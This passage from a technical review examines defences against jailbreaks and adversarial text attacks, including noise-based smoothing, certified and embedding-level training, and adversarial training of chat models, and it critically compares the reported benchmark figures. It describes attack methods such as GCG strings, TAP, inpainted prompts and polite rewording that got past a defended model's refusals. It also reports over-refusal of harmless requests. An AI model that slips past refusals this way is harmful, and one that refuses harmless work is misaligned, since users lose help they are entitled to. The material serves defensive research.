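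This kind of repair needs a vote on the answers themselves. SmoothLLM votes only on whether to refuse or comply, then returns the answer to one noisy copy. That answer should be no more accurate with 20 copies than with two, so the multiple-choice tests probably used a vote on the answers. Such a vote is impossible for a letter or a computer program, since hardly any two versions will be identical. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, performance fell steadily as q rose, even with ten copies.

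SmoothLLM needs N model calls per prompt instead of one. If the copies run in parallel, the user may hardly notice. Going from two copies to ten raised the running time for Llama-2 from 3.3 to about 4.4 seconds. But the operator still pays for the extra computing. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker needs far more computation, since GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce one string. However, the attacker makes those queries only when producing a new string, and SmoothLLM makes its extra calls on every prompt, including ordinary ones. With nine extra calls per prompt, the defender's extra calls outnumber the attacker's queries if fewer than about one prompt in 28,000 contains a new attack.

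A variant of SmoothLLM uses the noisy copies only to decide whether to answer, then answers the original prompt. On IFEval, it matched the undefended model at every noise level, and GCG's success rate was at most 2% on four models. However, the rule printed in the paper can't be right, because it returns the answer to the original prompt unless every noisy copy produces a jailbreak. The attacker would get a harmful answer even when the noise had disrupted the attack. Presumably the real rule answers the original prompt only if every copy gets past the refusal check.

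### Noise on embeddings

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, tried to disturb the attacker's string without misspelling the user's words. Their defence, RESTA, adds random noise to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. One version changes only the length of each embedding vector and keeps its direction, which may carry much of the meaning.

RESTA also makes voting possible for free text. The model predicts the next token of the answer from each of ten noisy copies of the prompt, and the most common prediction is added to the answer for all ten. After 20 tokens the voting stops, and the model finishes the answer from the original prompt. The first few tokens matter most because an answer that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. For a 500-token answer, the model produces 680 tokens and must also process the noisy prompts. SmoothLLM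 with ten copies would produce about 5,000 tokens. But RESTA needs access to the model's internals, whereas SmoothLLM works with any model that accepts prompts.

Hase and colleagues report the results below for Vicuna-13B. AlpacaEval is the rate at which another model, GPT-4o, picks Vicuna's answers over a fixed set of reference answers. All figures are percentages, and σ is the strength of the embedding noise.

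| Defence | GCG success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swap | 7 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| 8% patch, with RESTA's voting | 44 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 50.3 | 27.5 |

The third row is a control, because it combines character noise with RESTA's way of voting. Hase and colleagues tried this with noise levels from 2% to 12%. Insert noise gave an AlpacaEval score of 46.1% at the 6% level and 41.5% at 8%. On their plots of attack success against AlpacaEval, embedding noise had a better trade-off than character noise on Vicuna, so the advantage doesn't come from the voting alone.

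The weaker RESTA setting lost only four points on AlpacaEval but almost 16 on IFEval, exactly as many as the character noise in the control. This may be because a small mistake can make an answer fail on IFEval. If the prompt asks for lowercase and the first 20 tokens contain capitals, the answer fails even if the rest is in lowercase. A user who mostly wants a fluent answer would hardly notice the defence, but someone who needs a particular format would.

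On Llama-2-7B, the trade-off was much smaller. Hase and colleagues tested another attack that relies on an optimised string, and it succeeded 69% of the time without a defence. Swapping only 2% of characters, with RESTA's voting, reduced this to zero, while AlpacaEval fell from 51.0% to 50.5% and IFEval from 38.3% to 34.2%. RESTA itself also stopped every attack, scoring 48.9% on AlpacaEval and 36.8% on IFEval. Optimised strings like this are fragile, so a little noise is enough to disrupt them. But Hase and colleagues chose the type and strength of noise separately for each attack and model after seeing the results, and a real defender would have to choose in advance.

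### Repairing the prompt before answering

Self-denoised smoothing fills in masked words before classifying a text. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to chat prompts. The method randomly alters characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of seven operations, such as correcting the spelling, paraphrasing, summarising or translating. The model answers the repaired copies, and a vote decides whether to refuse. If the vote is to answer, the user gets the model's response to the original prompt.

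The repair can be chosen at random or by a small neural network trained to stop attacks while keeping ordinary answers useful. The table also includes SemanticSmooth, an earlier defence that rewrites the copies without first adding noise. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B, GCG success | Vicuna-7B, IFEval | Llama-2-7B, GCG success | Llama-2-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, GCG success | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval |
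|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 38.1 | 49.4 | 36.6 | 19.4 | 61.6 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 19.8 | 0.8 | 17.0 | 12.0 | 31.3 |
| Rewriting only, random choice | 7.4 | 25.2 | 2.6 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 42.5 |
| Noise and repair, random choice | 3.4 | 30.5 | 0.3 | 28.7 | 3.1 | 52.4 |
| Rewriting only, trained choice | 2.2 | 35.4 | 0.0 | 30.9 | 2.4 | 56.2 |
| Noise and repair, trained choice | 0.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 |

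SmoothLLM roughly halved the IFEval score on all three models. When noise was combined with repair and a trained choice, the scores fell by only 1.4, 3.0 and 3.6 points. The standard error on 541 prompts is about two points, so none of these losses is conclusive alone. But GPT-3.5 also lost two points, and a drop on all four models suggests that the combined method still lowers scores slightly.

Most of the improvement over SmoothLLM comes from rewriting and the trained choice. Together they scored 35.4% on Vicuna without noise, against 36.7% with it. Lin and colleagues don't say which prompts they used to train the choice, so it is hard to know how well it would work on unfamiliar ones.

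Adding noise before the rewriting raised the IFEval score in every comparison, which is surprising because noise gives the model no extra information about the task. A likely explanation is that the new defence answers the original question after the vote, while SemanticSmooth answers a rewritten one. A fair control would have both defences answer the original question, or both answer a rewritten one.

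If that explanation is right, the remaining losses should mostly be over-refusals, since the model sees the original wording whenever it answers. But with a random choice of repairs, Vicuna would then have refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts it could otherwise have handled correctly, which seems too many. And in the paper's one harmless example, the model answers the repaired prompt. So it is unclear how much of the loss comes from refusals and how much from changed wording.

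### Whether repair removes the trade-off

Repair removes most of the performance loss that SmoothLLM causes on ordinary prompts, but it adds computation. Lin and colleagues report running times of 0.7 seconds for one copy, 1.6 for two and 7.7 for ten, although they write that their method adds no significant computing overhead. If every repair takes one model call, ten copies need ten repairs, ten trial answers and a final answer. Using two copies would avoid most of this computation, and it still kept GCG's success rate on Llama-2 at or below 1%, but Lin and colleagues report no IFEval score for that setting.

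Repairing a noisy prompt can also change the original meaning. In the harmless example, the user wants a letter in lowercase asking a friend to vote. The noisy copy led to an answer with capital letters. The repaired copy led to an answer in lowercase, but it asked for a "message" that encourages the friend to take part in voting. Such rewording hardly matters in a friendly letter, but it could in a contract or a line of code. In another example, the repair turned an attacker's meaningless string into new instructions about updating databases, so a fluent repair doesn't necessarily match what the user wrote.

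Training a model to read damaged prompts is another way to avoid the loss of accuracy. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Llama-3-8B this way cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. But another table in the paper gives an accuracy of 67.9% for what appears to be the same benchmark and setting, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

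The safest design for ordinary users is probably to use noisy or repaired copies of a prompt only to decide whether to refuse, and to answer the original. Changed wording then can't spoil an answer, and the remaining drawbacks are extra computing and over-refusal. IFEval is a poor test of over-refusal because few of its prompts look dangerous. A better test would use harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer, but none of these experiments includes such a test.

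## Training text classifiers on altered words

Unlike most of the defences for chat prompts, adversarial training changes the model's weights, so it can also affect the model's answers to ordinary text. The RTE comparison had no model fine-tuned on clean data alone, but experiments with smaller classifiers usually include that control.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Adversarial training instead looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

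min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x̃ in B(x) of L(f(x̃; θ), y) ]

Here B(x) is the set of permitted versions of the text x, including x itself, and L is the loss of the model f, with weights θ, on the version x̃ when the correct label is y. The "max" represents an attacker who picks the version with the highest loss. E is the average over the training examples, and the "min" means that training adjusts the weights to make that average as small as possible.

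A model that gets every worst case right also gets every clean text right, because the clean text is one of the permitted versions. Clean accuracy and robustness conflict when the model can't get every worst case right, because the objective doesn't reward a correct answer on a clean text if some altered version of it still fools the model.

The two kinds of adversarial training for text differ in what they permit. Word-substitution training lets each word change to one from a list, such as "film" to "movie". Embedding-level training adds a small vector δ to the word embeddings X, so the inner part becomes

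max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ; θ), y)

where ε limits the size of the change. The altered embeddings need not correspond to any real words. This makes them less realistic but much easier to find, because calculus shows in which direction the loss rises fastest. Word lists offer no such direction, so the attacker has to search.

### Guaranteed training against word substitutions

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained classifiers to withstand every permitted combination of substitutions. Each word had up to eight near-synonyms, and any number of words could change at once. The median IMDB review then has about 10³¹ permitted versions, far too many to check, and running an attack at every training step would have been too slow. They therefore calculated an upper limit on the worst-case loss:

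1. For each word, draw the smallest box that contains its own vector and those of all its substitutes.
2. Pass these boxes through the network, working out the lowest and highest value that each unit can take.
3. From the range of possible outputs, calculate u, the highest loss that any substitution could cause.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − κ)L + κu, where L is the loss on the clean text.

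The number κ sets the weight on robustness. At 0, this is ordinary training, and at 1, only the worst case counts.

The table shows results for a convolutional network, which processes text through a sliding window, and for a simpler model that adds up word vectors, ignoring word order. The attack was a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines damaging substitutions. The last column shows the share of texts that the model provably classifies correctly, whatever permitted substitutions the attacker makes. All figures are percentages.

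| Task and model | Training | Clean | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 89 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| IMDB, convolutional | Robust | 81 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI, word sum | Ordinary | 83 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| SNLI, word sum | Robust | 79 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

Robust training lowered clean accuracy by eight points on IMDB and four on SNLI, but it improves overall accuracy once about 10% or 11% of inputs are attacks of this kind. The guarantee covers far more changed words than random deletion does, but it applies only to near-synonyms from the list, not to typos or inserted words.

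Text augmentation was a weaker defence. Adding four randomly altered copies of each training review raised accuracy under attack on IMDB to only 35.2%, because a few random copies cover almost none of the possible altered versions of a review. On SNLI, where the attacker could change only one short sentence, accuracy under attack reached 68.5% with augmentation.

### Why clean accuracy fell

The robust network underfit its training data. It classified only 86% of the clean training reviews correctly, while the ordinary network classified 89% of unseen reviews correctly. Making the network deeper or wider didn't fix this. Jia and colleagues suggest that the substitutions act as noise, but note that a large enough network should fit noisy data too. They think better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

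The boxes plausibly cause part of the eight-point loss. A box around a few word vectors also contains many vectors that belong to no word, and the network has to withstand all of them. If so, that part of the loss comes from how the guarantee is calculated, and a better calculation could avoid it.

Some loss of clean accuracy may be harder to avoid. Jia and colleagues considered giving all near-synonyms the same vector, which would make substitutions harmless. But near-synonyms form chains, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Robust training keeps words separate but discourages the network from relying on small differences between neighbouring words, even though some of those differences are informative.

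### The curve of clean against robust accuracy

Jia and colleagues also retrained the convolutional network with final values of κ from 0.01 to 1 and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack, using 1,000 IMDB reviews. Among the best of these networks, those with somewhat lower clean accuracy were much more robust. For augmentation, the researchers varied the number of altered copies from 1 to 64, but no number made the network highly robust.

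The right trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of inputs are attacks, giving up one point of clean accuracy is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy under attack by more than (1 − q)/q points. This threshold is 9 points when 10% of inputs are attacks and 99 points when 1% are. The network in the table gained about 8.4 points under attack for each point of clean accuracy it lost. A small κ, or none, is therefore better when few attacks are expected.

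### Small changes to the embeddings

Embedding-level training has often raised clean accuracy instead. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, set out to improve ordinary performance and left security aside. They knew that adversarial training had cost image classifiers up to 10 or 15 points of clean accuracy, but earlier work on language had found gains. Their method fine-tunes a model in these steps:

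1. Add a small random vector δ to the embeddings of a text.
2. Calculate how the loss changes with δ and with the model's weights. The second result comes almost free with the first, hence the name.
3. Save the result for the weights, then move δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is now longer than ε, shorten it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then update the weights using the average of the saved results.

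The model therefore learns from several altered versions of each text, and not only from the worst one.

On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's test score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8, though the 88.8 came from an ensemble of seven models per task. On development data, the median score of five RoBERTa runs improved on all eight tasks. The largest gains were on tasks with little training data. Accuracy on RTE, one of these tasks, rose from 85.6% to 88.1%, while accuracy on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, rose from 90.2% to 90.6%. This suggests that the altered embeddings work like extra training data and help most when real examples are scarce. The RTE gain is only about seven more correct answers, but gains on all eight tasks are unlikely to be due to chance.

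These gains don't show that a classifier can resist attacks that edit the text without losing clean accuracy, because Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only against small changes to the embeddings. In Huang and colleagues' tests on IMDB, FreeLB gave little protection against replaced words. Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because some changes to embeddings match no word. This is true only if the permitted changes are large enough to reach the embeddings of other words, and with a small ε even a close synonym may be out of reach.

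A direct comparison fits this explanation. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, found that altering the input text gave better robustness, while altering embeddings gave better performance on ordinary data. The worst-case search may not be necessary for the gains on ordinary data. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a contest on formal logic, FreeLB led to the same score, 57.53, as a penalty for inconsistent predictions that takes less computation. The team did not use FreeLB on its larger model because of the extra computation.

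### Fine-tuning through a prompt

A change to ordinary fine-tuning can also make a classifier more robust, even if the model never sees an attacked example. Researchers usually turn RoBERTa into a classifier by adding a new output layer with random weights and then training the whole model. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a phrase such as "This movie is", followed by a blank, to the input and trains the model to fill the blank with a word that stands for the correct label. This method, MVP, updates all the weights, uses the full training set and averages the scores from four different phrases.

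The table gives clean accuracy and mean accuracy under four attacks, in per cent. The attacks are TextFooler, BERT-Attack, the synonym part of TextBugger, and a misspelling attack. BoolQ is a dataset of yes-or-no questions, each about a passage. InfoBERT is an earlier defence that discourages the model from using noisy information, and FreeLB++ is a later version of FreeLB.

| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | BoolQ, clean | BoolQ, attacked |
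|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual fine-tuning | 93.6 | 55.3 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 80.6 | 39.4 |
| With altered embeddings | 93.6 | 59.0 | 94.4 | 68.3 | 78.9 | 47.1 |
| FreeLB++ | 94.0 | 59.3 | 94.4 | 68.5 | 80.6 | 46.1 |
| InfoBERT | 94.0 | 58.4 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 81.5 | 46.3 |
| MVP | 93.9 | 61.3 | 94.3 | 72.1 | 82.0 | 50.7 |
| MVP with altered embeddings | 93.8 | 65.5 | 94.4 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 59.5 |

MVP raised accuracy under attack by about eight points over standard fine-tuning and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Raman and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier adversarial training defences by an average of 3.5 points across five datasets and three models. In this table, it outperformed the best of those defences by a little under three points.

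Adding adversarial training to MVP raised accuracy under attack by another four to nine points. Raman and colleagues report no loss of clean performance. Clean accuracy on BoolQ fell by 0.9 points, but with 1,000 test items and three runs, that drop is too small to be evidence of a loss.

Embedding-level training also did better here than in the IMDB test of FreeLB, with accuracy under attack three to eight points higher than with the usual fine-tuning. These gains are small compared with the 67 points that Jia and colleagues gained on IMDB, but they came with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The attacks, models and tasks all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the two methods alone.

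### Why the prompt helped

Raman and colleagues blame the random output layer. Early in fine-tuning, this layer sends arbitrary corrections back into the rest of the model, which can distort what the model learned from its original training text. MVP avoids the problem because it uses RoBERTa's original training task, filling in blanks, and so needs no new layer.

They tested this on BoolQ by removing most of the random weights but keeping the usual set-up. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 37.4%, and clean accuracy from 80.6% to 81.3%. Training a small output layer before the rest of the model had almost the same effect (37.5% and 81.6%). When they started from a RoBERTa with no previous training, MVP lost its advantage, scoring 11.7% under attack against 14.8% for the usual method. The meaning of the label words hardly mattered. Accuracy under attack was 42.1% with "jack" and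 "john" standing for the two answers, compared with 42.9% for sensible words.

The random layer explains only part of the gain. With a single phrase, MVP scored 35.9% under TextFooler on BoolQ, slightly below the usual method with fewer random weights. Using four phrases added another seven points, about half of MVP's total gain on that test. An attacker then has to find words that mislead the model on the average of four prompts, which is harder than misleading it on one. MVP's clean accuracy was about 82% with one phrase or four.

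### A contrary result with few examples

Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion about prompts in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on only 64 examples per class and tested it on six GLUE tasks. The attacked texts came from AdvGLUE, a fixed collection that people had checked for validity.

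The main prompt method, LM-BFF, adds similar solved examples to the input while the model trains. PET trains separate models with four different prompts and combines their answers. iPET also uses unlabelled texts, which earlier versions of the model label. All figures are average percentages.

| Training | Clean | Attacked | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, all examples | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 |
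| Usual, 64 per class | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1 |
| LM-BFF | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| PET | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2 |
| iPET | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1 |

Nookala and colleagues call LM-BFF less robust because its relative drop is larger than with either version of the usual method. Like attack success rate, the relative drop penalises a method for doing well on clean text. With the same 64 examples per class, LM-BFF scored 15 points higher than the usual method on clean text and about the same on attacked text, so it is the better classifier of the two whatever the share of attacks. The model trained on all the examples beat LM-BFF on both clean and attacked text, but it had far more data.

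The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Raman and colleagues compared methods trained on the same amount of data and ran a new attack against each model. Nookala and colleagues compared a model trained on few examples with one trained on all of them, using attacked texts that were not designed against either model. Both found that several prompts are more robust than one. PET scored six points higher than LM-BFF on attacked texts and three points lower on clean ones, so it scores higher overall only if more than about a third of inputs are attacked. iPET gained seven points on attacked texts and lost less than one on clean ones, so its threshold is about 8%.

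More data and larger models improved accuracy on both clean and attacked texts. With 256 examples per class instead of 16, LM-BFF's accuracy on MNLI rose from 69.1% to 83.2% on clean texts and from 49.1% to 53.6% on attacked texts. On SST-2, replacing the smallest ALBERT with the largest raised accuracy from 85.6% to 94.0% on clean texts and from 34.2% to 54.1% on attacked texts.

### Detecting machine-written text

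Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, compared text augmentation and adversarial training on a task with real attackers, telling machine-written text from human writing. Someone who wants to pass off a chatbot's essay as his own has a reason to alter its words. Their method, GREATER, combines changes to embeddings with changes to words:

1. A separate model estimates which words matter most to the detector.
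2. The program shifts the embeddings of those words in the direction that most changes that model's prediction, then looks up which real words fit the shifted embeddings.
3. It substitutes these words one at a time until the detector answers "human", then undoes any substitutions that turn out to be unnecessary.
4. The detector trains on the original and altered texts with equal weight, while the attacking program also learns from the detector's answers.

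All the detectors used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. Virtual adversarial training makes small changes to the embeddings and penalises any shifts in the prediction, so it doesn't need labels. The table also includes a variant that adjusts the changes word by word. A2T is a word-substitution attack that uses the detector's internal calculations. The first three columns show attack success rates, and the last two show accuracy on German and Urdu texts, apparently without an attack. All figures are percentages.

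| Defence | A2T | TextFooler | GREATER's attack | German | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.47 | 72.29 | 96.58 | 68.30 | 56.01 |
| Random deletion (CERT-ED) | 6.24 | 11.07 | 62.17 | 55.60 | 66.60 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 29.12 | 69.25 | 89.26 | 67.44 | 63.33 |
| Word-by-word variant | 54.64 | 94.02 | 85.02 | 59.37 | 59.04 |
| GREATER | 5.09 | 6.11 | 46.08 | 72.86 | 66.24 |

Against A2T, GREATER and random deletion differed by only 1.15 points, which could easily be chance on at most 500 texts. The embedding-level methods again gave little protection against word substitution, and the word-by-word variant made the detector easier to fool with A2T and TextFooler. GREATER also helped against attacks not used in training. Paraphrasing succeeded 70.58% of the time without a defence, 34.08% when the altered training texts stayed fixed instead of changing with the detector,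 and 3.45% with GREATER. But GREATER's own attack still fooled the trained detector 46% of the time, so the success rates of about 5% hold only for weaker attackers.

Li and colleagues don't report clean accuracy on the English texts used for the attacks. This omission matters more here than on most tasks because the attacker alters only machine-written texts. If a detector labelled every text machine-written, the attack success rate would be zero, but the detector would misclassify every human-written text.

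The German and Urdu results are the nearest substitute. Average accuracy across the two languages was 62.2% without a defence, 61.1% with random deletion, 65.4% with virtual adversarial training and 69.6% with GREATER. These scores are poor for a two-way task, probably because the detectors were trained mainly on English. The scores may therefore not show how each defence affects accuracy on English text.

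The German results suggest that detectors' mislabelling of human texts as machine-written is a real problem. Li and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of machine-written texts that a detector catches with the share of its "machine" labels that are correct. If half of the German texts were human-written, the accuracy and F1 scores together imply that the undefended detector mislabelled about 60% of them, compared with about 87% after random deletion and about 49% with GREATER. Random deletion therefore seems to have made the detector much more likely to mislabel human texts in German, an error that attack success rate doesn't measure.

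## Training chat models against harmful requests

Just as a detector can flag human writing as machine-written, a chat model can refuse a harmless request. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it is the most visible cost of training a chat model to resist jailbreaks. Several tests measure over-refusal and other losses of usefulness:

- XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. The score is the share that the model answers.
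- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.
- GSM8K has school mathematics problems that take several steps.
- MT-Bench has short conversations, and another model grades the replies.

One XSTest prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that Llama-2 refused to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

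### Training on altered embeddings

Adversarial training for chat models keeps the worst-case search used for classifiers, but the search now aims at a particular harmful answer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced a method called CAT:

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a refusal ("Sorry, I can't do that").
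2. Shift the request's embeddings in ten small steps, each making the harmful answer more likely.
3. Update the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely, given the shifted embeddings.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well.

Step 4 is meant to keep the model useful (*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, 2026). Without it, the model can learn to refuse everything.

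Tests such as MMLU can miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. A model that refuses most requests in conversation may still pick the right options without these markers. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the problem in R2D2, an older defence that uses GCG strings in training. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and a polite request also got it to explain how to build a bomb. It had apparently learned to refuse commands, because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands.

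*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) shows a gap between the two kinds of test. R2D2 scored 56.1% on MMLU, almost the same as the undefended Zephyr-7B (56.2%), but answered only 33.6% of the XSTest prompts, while Zephyr answered 98.8%.

MixAT starts about half of its searches from a persuasive rewording of the harmful request and then shifts the embeddings as CAT does. On Llama-3-8B, at least one of seven attacks succeeded for 90% of harmful requests before training, 82.5% after CAT and 25% after MixAT. The share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 98.0% to 48.4% with CAT and 40.0% with MixAT. On Zephyr, MixAT was better than CAT on both measures. MixAT also lowered the XSTest score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 98.8% to 47.2%. The attack figures come from only 40 requests, so their standard errors are as large as eight points.

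### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that these methods search thoroughly around each training request but cover too few kinds of request. A model may resist an optimised string and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) therefore works backwards from harmful answers to a wider range of prompts:

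1. Start from a harmful answer, and ask a diffusion language model for prompts that could have led to it. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in a gap anywhere in a text, including the prompt before a given answer. Hu and colleagues call this inpainting, and generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours.
2. Try the prompts on the model that needs defending, and keep the 16 per behaviour that draw the most harmful answers.
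3. Train on these prompts with shifted embeddings, as in CAT.
4. On ordinary conversations, penalise the model for departing from its original answers.

The quantity to minimise is

E [ max over δ of ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) ) ] + λ E [ KL( p₀ ‖ p ) ]

where x is a generated prompt, δ the shift in its embeddings, y the harmful answer and r a refusal. The model in training is p, and p₀ is the original. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which kNN-ICL used to compare predictions, and the number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

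Suppose the original model answers a harmless question with 90% probability and refuses with 10%. If training changes this to 80% and 20%, the penalty is 0.04. At 50% each it is 0.37, and at 10% and 90% it is 1.76. The penalty therefore allows small changes but strongly discourages turning a likely answer into a likely refusal. However, it applies only to the conversations in the training data. If few of them resemble XSTest prompts, the penalty may do little to prevent over-refusal on XSTest.

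Hu and colleagues also prove that training on prompts generated backwards from answers can approximate training on real harmful prompts. If the loss never exceeds M in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average of ε in total variation (a distance from 0 to 1), then the average worst-case losses on the two differ by at most 2Mε. Nobody has measured ε, and at ε = 1 the bound is trivial. The theorem also assumes unfiltered prompts, whereas DAT keeps only the most effective 16 in 1,000.

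### The curve of robustness against compliance

When λ is zero, the objective does not penalise the model for refusing ordinary requests. As λ increases, the model answers more harmless prompts but becomes less robust, until λ is so large that training can hardly change the model.

Hu and colleagues plotted such a curve for Llama-3-8B, with resistance to inpainted prompts against the share of XSTest prompts answered. DAT did better than CAT and MixAT at every setting. Even when it answered nearly as many XSTest prompts as the original model, it was about as robust as the earlier methods. The curve doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Hu and colleagues varied the number of steps in the embedding search as well as λ.

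The table gives their main results as percentages. "Any attack" is the share of 100 harmful behaviours for which at least one of five attacks succeeded. The MixAT models' training data also included some GCG strings.

| Model | Training | Inpainting success | Any attack | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
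| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 75 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

On Llama 3, the three methods answered almost the same share of XSTest prompts, so their robustness can be compared directly. DAT resisted 68% of the inpainting attacks, MixAT 23% and CAT 12%. DAT still lost about 20 points on XSTest, the same as CAT. On Qwen, DAT was far more robust than CAT, but its XSTest answer rate was eight points lower. It also lost 4.6 points on an easy science test, while CAT lost less than one.

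Inpainting is a favourable test for DAT because the same technique produced its training prompts. Against the other four attacks, DAT had no clear advantage over CAT on Llama 3. Those attacks' success rates add up to 17% against CAT and 18% against DAT, so together the four succeeded on at most that share of the behaviours. Inpainted prompts are still a realistic threat, because they often work on several models and an attacker can reuse them.

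Better training prompts improved robustness without increasing over-refusal. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting attacks fell from 54% to 22%, while the XSTest score stayed near 40%. When they used the 16 least effective prompts instead, and held the share of harmless prompts answered equal, attacks succeeded 61% of the time.

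MixAT training appears to lower Llama 3's XSTest score by about 50 points in one paper and about 20 in the other. Both papers tested the same published MixAT model and got similar scores, 47.6% and 45.6%, but the untouched Llama 3 scored 98.0% in the first paper and 66.0% in the second. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, the untouched model refused fewer than one in ten of the harmless prompts, which supports the higher starting score. Perhaps Hu and colleagues scored hedged answers more strictly, which would matter less for the trained models because they tend to refuse outright.

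### Losses in mathematics and conversation

The XSTest losses above came with little change on MMLU. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss in mathematics when they tested latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the activations in a model's hidden layers instead of its input embeddings.

Latent Personality Alignment (LPA) also disturbs the model's activations during training but uses no harmful requests. The model learns to agree with 45 statements of good character, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 statements about traits such as malice. It has to keep giving these answers while the training program searches for disturbances that would reverse them. The idea is that a model with a stable, conscientious character will also refuse harmful requests.

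In the table, the GCG and TAP figures are attack success rates. TAP uses another language model to try many rewordings of a request. The MMLU and GSM8K figures are accuracies in per cent, and the MT-Bench figure is a grade out of ten.

| Model | Training | GCG | TAP | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 27 | 26 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 7.94 |
| Llama 3 | CAT | 1 | 19 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 6.86 |
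| Llama 3 | LAT | 0 | 6 | 61.3 | 45.8 | 7.63 |
| Llama 3 | LPA | 0 | 6 | 61.4 | 73.7 | 7.34 |
| Llama 3 | LPA, tuned for robustness | 0 | 3 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 4.67 |
| Llama 2 | None | 40 | 21 | 46.4 | 24.4 | 6.32 |
| Llama 2 | CAT | 16 | 34 | 45.4 | 22.4 | 5.55 |
| Llama 2 | LAT | 0 | 1 | 43.8 | 7.7 | 1.89 |
| Llama 2 | LPA | 34 | 20 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 6.18 |

On Llama 3, LAT and LPA were about equally robust to most attacks, but LAT lost almost 30 points on GSM8K, while LPA lost less than two. MMLU alone would not have shown this difference. A plausible reason is that a multiple-choice question needs only one letter as an answer, while a mathematics problem needs several correct steps in a row, and a small disruption can spoil any of them. On MT-Bench, however, LAT scored slightly higher than LPA.

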